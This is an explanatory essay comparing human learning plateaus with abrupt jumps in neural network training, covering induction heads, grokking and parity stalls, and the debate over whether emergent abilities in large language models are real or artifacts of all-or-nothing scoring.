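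Muckatira and colleagues did not find the same lag when they divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes. But a random division does not control for the fact that phrases that appear in a sample of web text are probably more common and made of more familiar words. The model might have done better on them even without seeing those exact phrases. The researchers also chose kinds of grammar that the models learned neither too early nor too late, so we can't tell from the five cases how common the lag is.

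Language models seem to handle some familiar material well before they generalise to similar material, but the known delays are much milder than in arithmetic. At the start of the lag, accuracy on seen phrases had reached only 80 per cent, and accuracy on unseen phrases was often rising at the same time. Communications of the ACM reports that image networks can become much better at recognising deliberately distorted images long after ordinary training would have ended, and that the researchers involved consider this grokking. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) disputes that label.

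### Perfect practice

Richard Baraniuk, one of the researchers who worked on distorted images, compared grokking to the popular idea that people need 10,000 hours of practice to become experts. But a network that is about to grok already gets full marks on everything it practises, whereas Reynolds still couldn't receive messages fast enough and SF still couldn't repeat longer strings of digits. A human equivalent of grokking would be a pupil who has memorised every answer in an exercise book, goes through it for months without a mistake, and then becomes able to solve problems that are not in it.

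Networks and people also keep changing for different reasons. A person whose progress has stalled still makes mistakes or runs out of time, and can use these failures to look for a better method. The network already gets its training examples right, so it keeps changing because of a penalty on its weights or the tiny loss that remains. A person with full marks has no such pressure, though they might look for a method that takes less effort.

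People who practise the same few problems repeatedly often move in the opposite direction. Delaney's participants began by calculating products such as 45 × 27 and ended by remembering them. That looks more like ungrokking, and Varma's theory suggests a possible reason, which is that storing the answers can be more efficient than using a rule when there are only a few examples.

The children studied by Siegler and Stern come a little closer to grokking. They could already work out 18 + 5 − 5 by adding and then subtracting before they discovered that the fives cancel. But unlike a network that has only memorised its examples, they could also work out sums they had never seen.

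## Do networks stall because a component skill is missing?

Networks can also stall while they are still making mistakes on what they practise, as Will Reynolds did. Researchers often study these stalls by giving a network new examples at every step, so that it has nothing to memorise and its training and test losses are nearly the same. If the loss stays flat and then drops, the network may have lacked a component skill, as Bryan and Harter's hierarchy of habits would suggest. But tiny starting weights can also cause a stall, as can a rule that doesn't lower the loss until the network has learned nearly all of it.

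### A slow start from small weights

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied a network simple enough to solve exactly. It learns which properties belong to which things, for example that a canary can fly and an oak has bark. It has two layers of weights, and its units only add up their inputs. The data contain patterns, such as the difference between animals and plants, and the network learns each one according to the same equation:

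τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here a is the strength of the pattern in the network's answers, s is its strength in the data, and τ sets the speed of learning. The three researchers had worked out the mathematics in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

When a is close to zero, the right-hand side is too, so the pattern grows very slowly. This happens because the strengths of the two layers of weights multiply, as two strengths do in Varma's simulation of grokking. Growth slows again as a approaches s, because little error remains.

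With s and τ both set to 1, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength always takes 2.2 units of time. Reaching 10 per cent takes 2.4 units if a starts at 0.001 and 5.8 if it starts at 0.000001. A network with a single layer of weights has no initial wait, because it follows an exponential curve from the beginning.

| Time | One layer, from 0 | Two layers, from 0.001 | Two layers, from 0.000001 |
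|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 86% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 100% | 99% | 14% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The network makes steady progress during the wait, in the sense that a grows about sevenfold in every unit of time, but the loss barely changes. When a rises tenfold from 0.001 to 0.01, the squared error on the pattern falls by less than 2 per cent.

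No skill has to come first in this network, and larger starting weights would shorten the stall. Yet the network can still seem to build later skills on earlier ones, because it separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Learning a pattern takes roughly (τ/s) × ln(s/a₀), where s is the pattern's strength in the data, a₀ is its starting strength in the network, and τ is a time constant. A pattern half as strong in the data therefore takes nearly twice as long to learn. The network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the data, and the finer ones don't depend on them. The order in which a learner picks up skills is therefore weak evidence that one skill is built from another.

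The same network can also get worse at something during training. When it has learned some of the broader patterns but not yet the difference between birds and fish, it predicts more strongly for a while that a salmon can fly, before the prediction weakens. In a person, a temporary drop in accuracy like this might look like an experiment with a new strategy.

### No credit for a partly right rule

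In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a puzzle in which a nearly correct solution is no better than guessing. The network sees a string of, say, 50 random binary digits and must determine whether the number of 1s at a few secret positions, say three, is odd or even. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50. A learner that uses two correct positions and one wrong one is right only half the time, because the digit it ignores reverses the answer half the time.

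Many kinds of network solved such puzzles, usually by doing no better than guessing for a long stretch before their errors suddenly dropped. They probably weren't searching at random for the right positions during that stretch. A random search sometimes succeeds in its first few tries, but across a million runs Barak and colleagues saw none that finished far ahead of the typical time. Runs that began with the same weights also finished at similar times, even when they were trained on different examples.

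They concluded that the network improves throughout the flat stretch. From the first step, the corrections to its weights slightly favour the secret positions. This effect is too small to see in a handful of examples, but it builds up over many steps. The distance between the weights and their starting values changed gradually while accuracy stayed at chance.

For a simplified network, they proved that if there are at least three secret positions, the share of training time spent with an error rate of 49 per cent or more approaches 100 per cent as the string gets longer. In this network, the correction to each useful weight is proportional to the product of the other useful weights, so with three positions, doubling all three weights makes each grow four times as fast. The slow start and the parity stall therefore both arise because several small quantities multiply.

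One could call the secret positions component skills, but a network that has found only two of the three is no more accurate than one that has found none. A Morse code receiver who knows only the letters can still write down a message. So the network stalls at chance, while Reynolds stalled at a speed that had taken him four months to reach.

### Induction heads

The best-studied case of a missing component skill comes from transformers. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the network reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head makes the network more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

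The head can't do this alone, because it has to find a token that came after "Mrs", and the position of "Dursley" at first holds information only about "Dursley". A previous-token head in an earlier layer has to add a record of the previous token to each position. The induction head can then search for a token that came after "Mrs" and copy it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed the heads through training in 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Their loss was lower on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, and this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Models with one layer never formed induction heads because they had no earlier layer to supply the record.

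With the change, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where the name appears several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues then supplied the missing part. A head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a key attached to each earlier token. They replaced every key with a mixture:

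new key = m × key of this token + (1 − m) × key of the token before it

The models learned m, a number between 0 and 1, during training. One-layer models now showed the sudden improvement, and models with more layers showed it earlier than before. This experiment comes close to doing for a network what nobody could have done for Reynolds, which is to give him automatic letter habits overnight and see whether his plateau ended sooner.

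The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for them, and the induction heads might have formed alongside some other change that caused most of the improvement. They mention one candidate, a general ability to combine what different layers compute, which would help with many skills besides copying.

### Several parts at once

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found that the stall has more than one cause, although the previous-token head looks like the single missing component. That head forms early, which has made it a candidate warning sign. The researchers showed small transformers two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one character and asked for its label. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so the network could answer only by using the label given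 earlier in the same example.

The networks had five possible labels to choose from, but they soon reached 50 per cent accuracy by guessing between the two they had just seen. Their accuracy stayed there for a long time and then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Singh and colleagues repeated the training with some computations fixed at their correct values from the start, so the network had to learn only the rest.

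| Supplied from the start | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Where the previous-token head looks | Much the same |
| Everything the previous-token head does | A drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Everything except copying the label | Smooth fall with no plateau |

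Researchers identified three parts of the task: recording the previous token, matching the current character to the earlier one, and copying the label. The network learned each part smoothly, or nearly so, when it already had the other two. It stalled when it had to learn several together.

To see why, suppose a network's success depends on the product a × b × c, where each letter stands for the quality of one part. If all three are 0.1, the product is 0.001, and raising a to 0.2 adds only another 0.001. If b and c are already 1, the same improvement in a adds 0.1. This model is Saxe's equation with whole components in place of layers of weights. The parts can develop at the same time, but improving one helps little until the others are fairly good.

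Singh and colleagues could also change which part delayed the jump. Using more kinds of character made matching take longer to learn but not copying, while using more labels made copying much harder without affecting matching. The jump came later in both cases, so the overall learning curve couldn't show which part was responsible.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that text length also matters. In the simplified transformer they analysed, the time before an induction head emerged grew with the square of the length of the text it had to search, so doubling the length made the wait about four times as long. Only three of the directions in which the weights could have changed mattered for the head's emergence. The number is the same as Singh's, but it comes from a different model, and the two sets of three need not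 correspond.

### Is it always the attention pattern?

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for a common cause of loss plateaus across several tasks. In the main task, a small transformer reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then adds each neighbouring pair, keeping the remainder after division by 17. For an input beginning 3, 5, 14, the correct output begins 3, 8, 2.

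The network learned to copy the first number almost at once but got most of the rest wrong during the plateau. It also solved the easy part of some other tasks early. When adding numbers of up to four digits, for instance, it first learned to tell whether the sum would have a fifth digit. Its wrong answers tended to repeat a single number.

To add a pair, the network has to use the right two inputs. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of its attention that went to those inputs. This share began rising while the loss was still nearly flat, and eventually went from close to zero to about 80 per cent. The network learned faster when they multiplied this attention by ten from the start, and the plateau lasted longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2.

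They also took parts from a trained network and put them into a new one. Given the trained attention pattern, the new network learned the rest quickly and without a significant plateau, but it stalled as before when given the trained layers that process each position separately. Almost any head start might be expected to help, but only the attention pattern removed the stall. This is good evidence that the network had stalled because it lacked that pattern.

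Large language models share some of the symptoms. At step 150, a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights had nearly identical internal states for different tokens, with an average similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. By step 600, the average had fallen to 0.43. But Gopalani and Hu did not supply a finished attention pattern to these models, so the shared symptoms don't establish that the cause is the same. They also leave open why the attention pattern takes so long to learn.

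Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one moment at a time and carry a state forward, can stall for a different reason. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, considered a network that has to output 0 until a set time T and then switch to 1. They reduced it to one equation:

dκ/dt = r + κ²

κ is the network's state, which starts at zero, and r is the only quantity it can learn. If r is small and positive, the state lingers near zero for about π/(2√r) units of time before it shoots upwards and the output switches. An r of 0.01 gives a delay of 16 units, and an r of 0.0001 gives 157. Dinc and colleagues call the place where the state lingers a ghost point. In small recurrent networks, ghost points formed before the sudden improvement.

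To learn a long delay, the network must move r very close to zero without going past it. If one correction makes r negative, the state never escapes and the output stays at 0. A network that gives very confident answers then gets almost no guidance, because a slightly different r would produce the same wrong output, so the flat stretch may never end. Dinc and colleagues found two remedies, neither of which supplies a missing skill. One makes the outputs less confident, and the other lets training adjust the connections in more independent ways.

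### Grammar after structure

All these tasks are artificial. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examines a more natural case, BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Early in training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly began linking grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply at that point, and the model's scores on grammar tests jumped afterwards. When the researchers penalised these links throughout training, the model did not develop normal grammatical ability, so that ability depended on the links and did not merely appear after them.

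But penalising the links only briefly, at the start of training, produced a better model. The structure evidently competed with other useful things the model could have learned. Learning a component too early can therefore be harmful even if a later skill requires it, which the hierarchy of habits gives no reason to expect.

Under the penalty, the model also got better at using surrounding words. This ability improved in a series of jumps, first with long stretches of context and then with shorter ones, while the model's overall loss on new text fell smoothly.

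### Many small jumps in a smooth total

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that smooth totals generally arise in this way. In their model, a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first. If the skills are ranked by usefulness, the k-th one is needed with a frequency of:

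p_k ∝ k^-(α + 1)

After the network has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is:

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^-α

L_n is the loss at that point, and L_∞ is the loss that would remain if the network learned every skill. If α is 0.4, the network needs the tenth skill about 4 per cent as often as the first, and the hundredth less than 0.2 per cent as often. Learning ten times as many skills removes 60 per cent of the gap between L_n and L_∞. This is the same kind of curve as the power law of practice, which Rosenbloom and Newell derived from a similar assumption about chunks.

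Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on 500 parity puzzles at once, each with its own three secret positions. Some puzzles were far more common than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly over training steps. The total loss also fell smoothly as network size increased, with larger networks solving more of the rare puzzles. Averaging over people can likewise hide individual leaps that happen at different times.

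The pattern is less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, but more often it fell at several. This could be because predicting most tokens takes many skills, or because learning is simply gradual. They had only one training run per size, so chance may have produced some of the sharp drops.

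On this account, a jump shows up in the total loss only if it affects a great many tokens. Induction heads affect that many because almost any text repeats itself. Olsson and colleagues report that the loss curve had a visible bump only when these heads formed, and that learning a skill such as arithmetic would not noticeably change the curve.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for the less visible jumps by training a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. They tracked the loss on each digit of the answer separately. Because a single digit may depend on several skills, they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved. They then automatically grouped digits whose curves had similar shapes.

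To get the tens digit of 248 + 137, a model must add 4, 3 and the 1 carried from 8 + 7. When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, digits that needed a carry made up at most 51 per cent of any group. When they used the split curves instead, such digits made up 97 per cent of one group. The average loss had levelled off by about step 1,000, but more than a third of the groups based on split curves had their main breakthrough after that.

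The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Searching many directions gives more chances of finding one nearly pure group, and an older method that splits the loss by individual weights reached 79 per cent. A jump along one direction may also coincide with worsening along others, so it needn't mean that the network suddenly became better at carrying. Kangaslahti and colleagues found similar hidden changes for points of grammar in a model trained on Wikipedia, but that model had only 40 million weights.

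The quantization model treats skills as independent, so no skill is a component of another. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a different kind of sequence, the Domino model, in which the network starts learning one skill as it finishes another. If α is 0.4, a network needs 25 times as long to reach its tenth skill as its first under the quantization model, but ten times as long under the Domino model. Published results on how loss falls with training seem to fit the Domino model better in this respect, though its predictions are clearly wrong for some values of α.

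### Where the hierarchy of habits fits

Bryan and Harter's account of learning Morse code also holds for networks in one important way. Some skills are made up of component skills, and the full skill appears late, but supplying a component can make it appear sooner. The evidence is stronger for networks than for Morse code because researchers have added and removed the components themselves.

Bryan and Harter's explanation of the delay, a learner's limited attention, does not carry over to transformers. A transformer's attention is a way of choosing which earlier tokens to use, and practice doesn't free any of it up, because a half-learned attention head takes as much computation as a fully learned one. Training can also adjust every part of the network at each step. The Domino model comes closest to Bryan and Harter's explanation because its skills compete for a shared resource, but the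 stalls in Singh's and Gopalani's networks don't require such competition.

The hidden progress is different too. Bryan and Harter thought that learners on a plateau were improving habits they already had, whereas in Gopalani and Hu's networks the missing component itself was improving before the score reflected it. A closer human match might be a learner driver coordinating the clutch and the accelerator, since skill with either pedal is of little use without the other.

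The two accounts also imply different remedies. Bryan and Harter would advise a stalled telegrapher to keep drilling letters, even after letter speed has stopped rising. But Singh's networks stalled even when they were given one part in perfect form, the pattern for finding the previous token, because they still had to learn the other parts together.

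## Are abilities that appear in larger models real jumps or effects of scoring?

The networks in Olsson's and Singh's experiments improved suddenly during training, and the researchers could look inside them for the parts that had formed. The jumps that made the term "emergence" well known in AI came instead from comparing the test scores of finished models. A test score can jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually, so we need to know how much of each jump comes from the scoring.

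### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models. On a typical task, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

On arithmetic tasks, including the addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. In another task, Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at this even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. PaLM, which had the same basic design but 540 billion weights and about eight times as much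 training computation, beat chance.

The size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. LaMDA, another family of models, needed 68 billion weights for the arithmetic test. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored above chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

### How a scoring rule makes a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a simpler explanation. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, its score is about p^L. The table shows these scores when L is 10.

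| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises, but the whole-answer score stays near zero for much of the improvement and then climbs quickly. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true.

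A short test can hide early progress. A model with p at 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand entirely right, so on a test with 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten, just like a model with no ability at the task. On a test with 10,000 questions, it would get about 10 right, which would distinguish the two models.

How abrupt the jump looks depends on how quickly p improves with size. In the paper's illustration, the loss on each token follows a power law, which makes the whole-answer score:

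score = e^(−L × (c/N)^a)

N is the number of weights, and c and a are positive constants. Requiring L correct tokens has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a). *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) also contains this factor. If a is 0.5, a model needs 100 times as many weights to reach a given score on ten-token answers as on one-token answers.

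On a logarithmic size axis, though, longer answers move this curve to the right without making it steeper. With a at 0.5, raising the ten-token score from 0.11 to 0.90 takes a model nearly 500 times larger, and with a at 1 it takes one 22 times larger. If a score rose that much when model size tripled, p itself would have to be improving unusually fast. But the models are often too far apart in size to tell. If one model has 7 billion weights and the next has 175 billion, even a gradual rise between them will look like a single step.

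### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scores for whole answers jumped when the answers were four or five digits long. They then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

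Four models are too few to show much about the shape of a curve. Schaeffer and colleagues' second result is more convincing. When they generated many more test questions, even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance, so it did not lack the ability entirely.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the right option as the most probable. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use these two rules. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Searching tens of thousands of combinations of tests, scoring rules and model families will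 also turn up some jumps by chance.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. They got a similar jump from networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network got three in a row right.

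These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring created any particular jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models, only claiming that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Smooth measures can mislead too

Wei and colleagues had already tried several scoring rules that give partial credit, and three tasks still showed jumps. But some of these rules are stricter than they seem. BLEU, for example, checks whether runs of one, two, three and four words match the correct answer, and the whole score is zero if any of these lengths has no matches. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words.

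Other measures can show progress where there is none. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so a lower score is better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain why this score can improve before a model has learned anything about the task.

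Suppose a model picks one of a question's four options at random and gives it a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 1.02. If it gave every option 0.25 instead, it would score 0.75 but be no better at identifying the right answer. Brier scores could therefore improve smoothly across a family of models just because the models become less confident in their guesses.

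Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probability LaMDA models gave to both right and wrong options rose with model size, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The gap in favor of the right options began to widen only at about the size where the score started to climb. Some of the smooth progress before the jump may therefore have had little to do with the task. Partial credit in arithmetic has a similar weakness, since a model that can't add can still earn some by getting the length and last digit of a sum right.

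The critics also found limits to continuous measures in their follow-up. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one benchmark, the probability of the right answer, out of everything the model could have written, correlated closely with training computation for about 90 per cent of questions. That share fell to 40 per cent when they measured the probability relative to the listed options only, and the Brier score did no better.

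A multiple-choice score can move erratically even when the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the right answer's probability triples from 0.02 to 0.06, while that of the only other option rises from 0.01 to 0.09. The right answer's share of the total falls from 67 per cent to 40 per cent, and the model switches to the wrong answer.

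### Jumps that remain

Researchers can avoid large gaps between models by testing checkpoints from partway through training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that on tasks where performance jumped between finished models, it improved smoothly, though noisily, during training. Du and colleagues also tested checkpoints, plotting performance against the models' loss on their training text instead of model size, but found that performance on some tasks stayed flat for a stretch.

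The study's main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. On eight of twelve tasks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of math word problems, all three models did no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2. Models of different sizes performed nearly the same at the same loss.

This suggests that size matters mainly because larger models reach a low loss sooner. A smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more or better text, which would explain why LLaMA with 13 billion weights could beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with a lower loss have and models with a higher loss lack.

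The threshold for the exam questions remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it. They did not run this check on the word problems. Performance also climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve looks more like the end of a plateau than a leap. The 2.2 figure is not universal, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

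Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with another continuous measure, based on the probability of the right option relative to the others. The jump disappeared for a set of questions in Persian but remained for MMLU and arithmetic. Scoring therefore seems to explain only some of the jumps.

They also found that a flat average can hide two opposite trends. Among models too small to show the jump, larger ones did worse on the hardest questions, while performance on the easiest ones rose and then fell. One hard question asked where heat "doesn't flow from". The smaller models gave less probability to the correct answer than to one that would have been right without the "doesn't". Gains on some questions may have offset losses on others, keeping the average flat until performance improved on both easy and hard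 questions.

Part of this pattern could come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They classed a question as hard if the smaller models did badly on it, then plotted the same models' results. The smaller models will have done badly on some of these questions by chance, and larger models would do better on those without any change in the trend.

Some abilities require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong argument against the mirage explanation. The result shows that some thresholds are not effects of scoring, but the jumps in Wei's collection may not have come from a shortage of layers.

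More recent reviews leave the question partly open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers dispute whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside the networks themselves.

### Different results at the same size

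A jump can also come from comparing only one training run per model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size, with different random seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. When tested on 40-digit numbers, the transformers at many sizes split into high and low scorers.

The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped once successful networks outnumbered the others. Suppose successful networks score 90, the others score 0, and the share of successes at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score rises evenly from 9 to 81, but a curve drawn from one network of each size would probably jump.

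To check whether scoring had caused the split, the researchers replaced the whole-answer score with the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two groups remained even with this continuous measure. A smooth average can therefore be consistent with real differences between individual networks, just as it can with sudden improvements by individual people.

Networks in these experiments still needed a minimum size to succeed. In one series, the smallest successful networks had three layers, but the success rate exceeded half only at much larger sizes. Plotting one run per size could therefore make the ability seem to need a much larger network than it does.

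Because training large language models from scratch dozens of times was too expensive, Rosie Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of Qwen2.5 models to random values and continued training them on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the training text, runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around that level or higher. The smaller model's split also appeared in its loss.

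The runs near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split mainly reflected whether models could follow that format. This was a real difference in ability, but not in knowledge of the 57 subjects. It is a reason for caution about other jumps on MMLU, including Du's, even those that remain when the scoring changes. Because every run began with mostly the same trained weights, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much complete training runs would vary.

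### When only a whole answer is useful

A common reply to the scoring critique is that users need whole answers. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number right is still wrong, and a program with one misplaced symbol may not run at all. If a model goes from 11 to 90 per cent on such tasks, its usefulness has jumped even if p rose smoothly from 0.80 to 0.99.

I think this reply is right about usefulness, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one measure and improves smoothly under another. It can under Wei's definition, which doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. But to compare these jumps with human plateaus, we need to know whether the learner changed suddenly or only the score did.

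In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) argues that debates about measures and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. In his view, an ability is emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of single units. That may be true, but an ability could be emergent in this sense and still develop gradually.

### The same test for people

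All-or-nothing scoring can create a plateau in a person's learning curve too. Suppose a typing teacher counts only 60-character lines typed without a mistake. If errors are independent, the share of perfect lines depends on the error rate as follows.

| Wrong keystrokes | Perfect lines |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 74% |

A student types 20 lines a week. When she halves her error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, she goes from no perfect lines in most weeks to about one, and she and her teacher may both think she is stuck. When she later halves it from 2 to 1 per cent, she types about five more perfect lines a week, which looks like a breakthrough. If the teacher had counted wrong keystrokes instead, the first improvement would have looked much larger than the second.

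All-or-nothing scoring can't explain Will Reynolds's plateau in Morse code, because his score was a speed in letters per minute, which could register small gains. It could have affected SF's digit span, because a string counted as correct only if he repeated every digit. Suppose he remembered each digit with the same probability, independently of the others, and his span was the length he got right half the time. A span of 7 digits would then require a probability of 0.906 per digit, and a span of 80 would require 0.991. The calculation is crude, because each digit is harder to remember in a longer string, but it shows how a small change in accuracy can produce a large change in span.

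But scoring does not explain all of SF's progress. His span fell when he couldn't turn the digits into running times, even though the scoring rule was the same.

### Telling a scoring effect from a change of method

The easiest way to check whether a jump comes from scoring is to rescore the same answers with several continuous measures and enough test items to detect rare successes. If the jump disappears, the original scoring rule was probably enough to produce it. If it remains, something else changed, although that could be the ability to follow a format. A smooth curve doesn't rule out jumps, because a single total can hide many sudden changes, as Kangaslahti and colleagues found in their addition network.

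The pattern of errors can help distinguish a new method from a gradual gain in accuracy. If a learner is only becoming more accurate, errors should become rarer on all kinds of question, and the whole-answer score should rise roughly in line with p^L. A new method should help mainly with the questions it applies to. For example, a model that can't carry can add 23 and 45 but not 27 and 45. If it learns to carry, it should improve suddenly on sums that require carrying and hardly at all on the rest. When the mental calculator G.G. changed methods, his results mostly followed this pattern.

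The best evidence on whether a jump is real comes from adding or removing the method behind it while keeping the scoring the same. Chase and Ericsson did this with SF, who memorized digits by treating them as running times. Olsson's team did it by giving transformers the missing part of an induction head.

A single performance curve can reflect both a scoring effect and a change of method. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a four-digit answer right rises slowly from 0.3 to 0.6, jumps to 0.9 when it learns to carry, and then rises slowly to 0.99. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.01 to 0.13, jumps to 0.66, and then rises to 0.96. Scoring only whole answers hides most of the early progress and exaggerates the jump, but accuracy on individual digits jumps too.

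Wei's arithmetic results may reflect both a scoring effect and a real jump. The loss was already falling among models whose whole-answer scores were still near zero, so the scoring did hide some progress. But the loss curve also bent at the model size where the scores jumped, which p^L alone doesn't explain.

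## Do people and networks jump alike on the same task?

Most of the people described so far practised typing, arithmetic or games, while the networks added numbers on a circle or completed repeated strings. Differences between their learning curves could therefore come from either the task or the learner. A few researchers have avoided this problem by giving networks the same task as people or animals. In the closest comparison, *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people and 99 small networks the same puzzle.

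### A cue that nobody mentioned

The people took part online. They saw a cloud of 200 moving dots, either orange or purple, and pressed one of two keys. After each answer they saw a happy or sad face, and they had to use this feedback to work out which key was correct. At first, the correct key depended only on how the dots moved. One key was correct for movement along one diagonal of the screen and the other key for movement along the other diagonal, while the colour changed at random.

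Löwe and colleagues then made the movement harder to see. On the hardest trials, only 5 per cent of the dots moved together. People got 60 and 63 per cent right at the two hardest levels, where guessing would give 50, and did not improve over 200 trials. After 400 trials in all, the colour began to match the correct key every time. The participants were not told, but anyone who noticed could ignore the movement.

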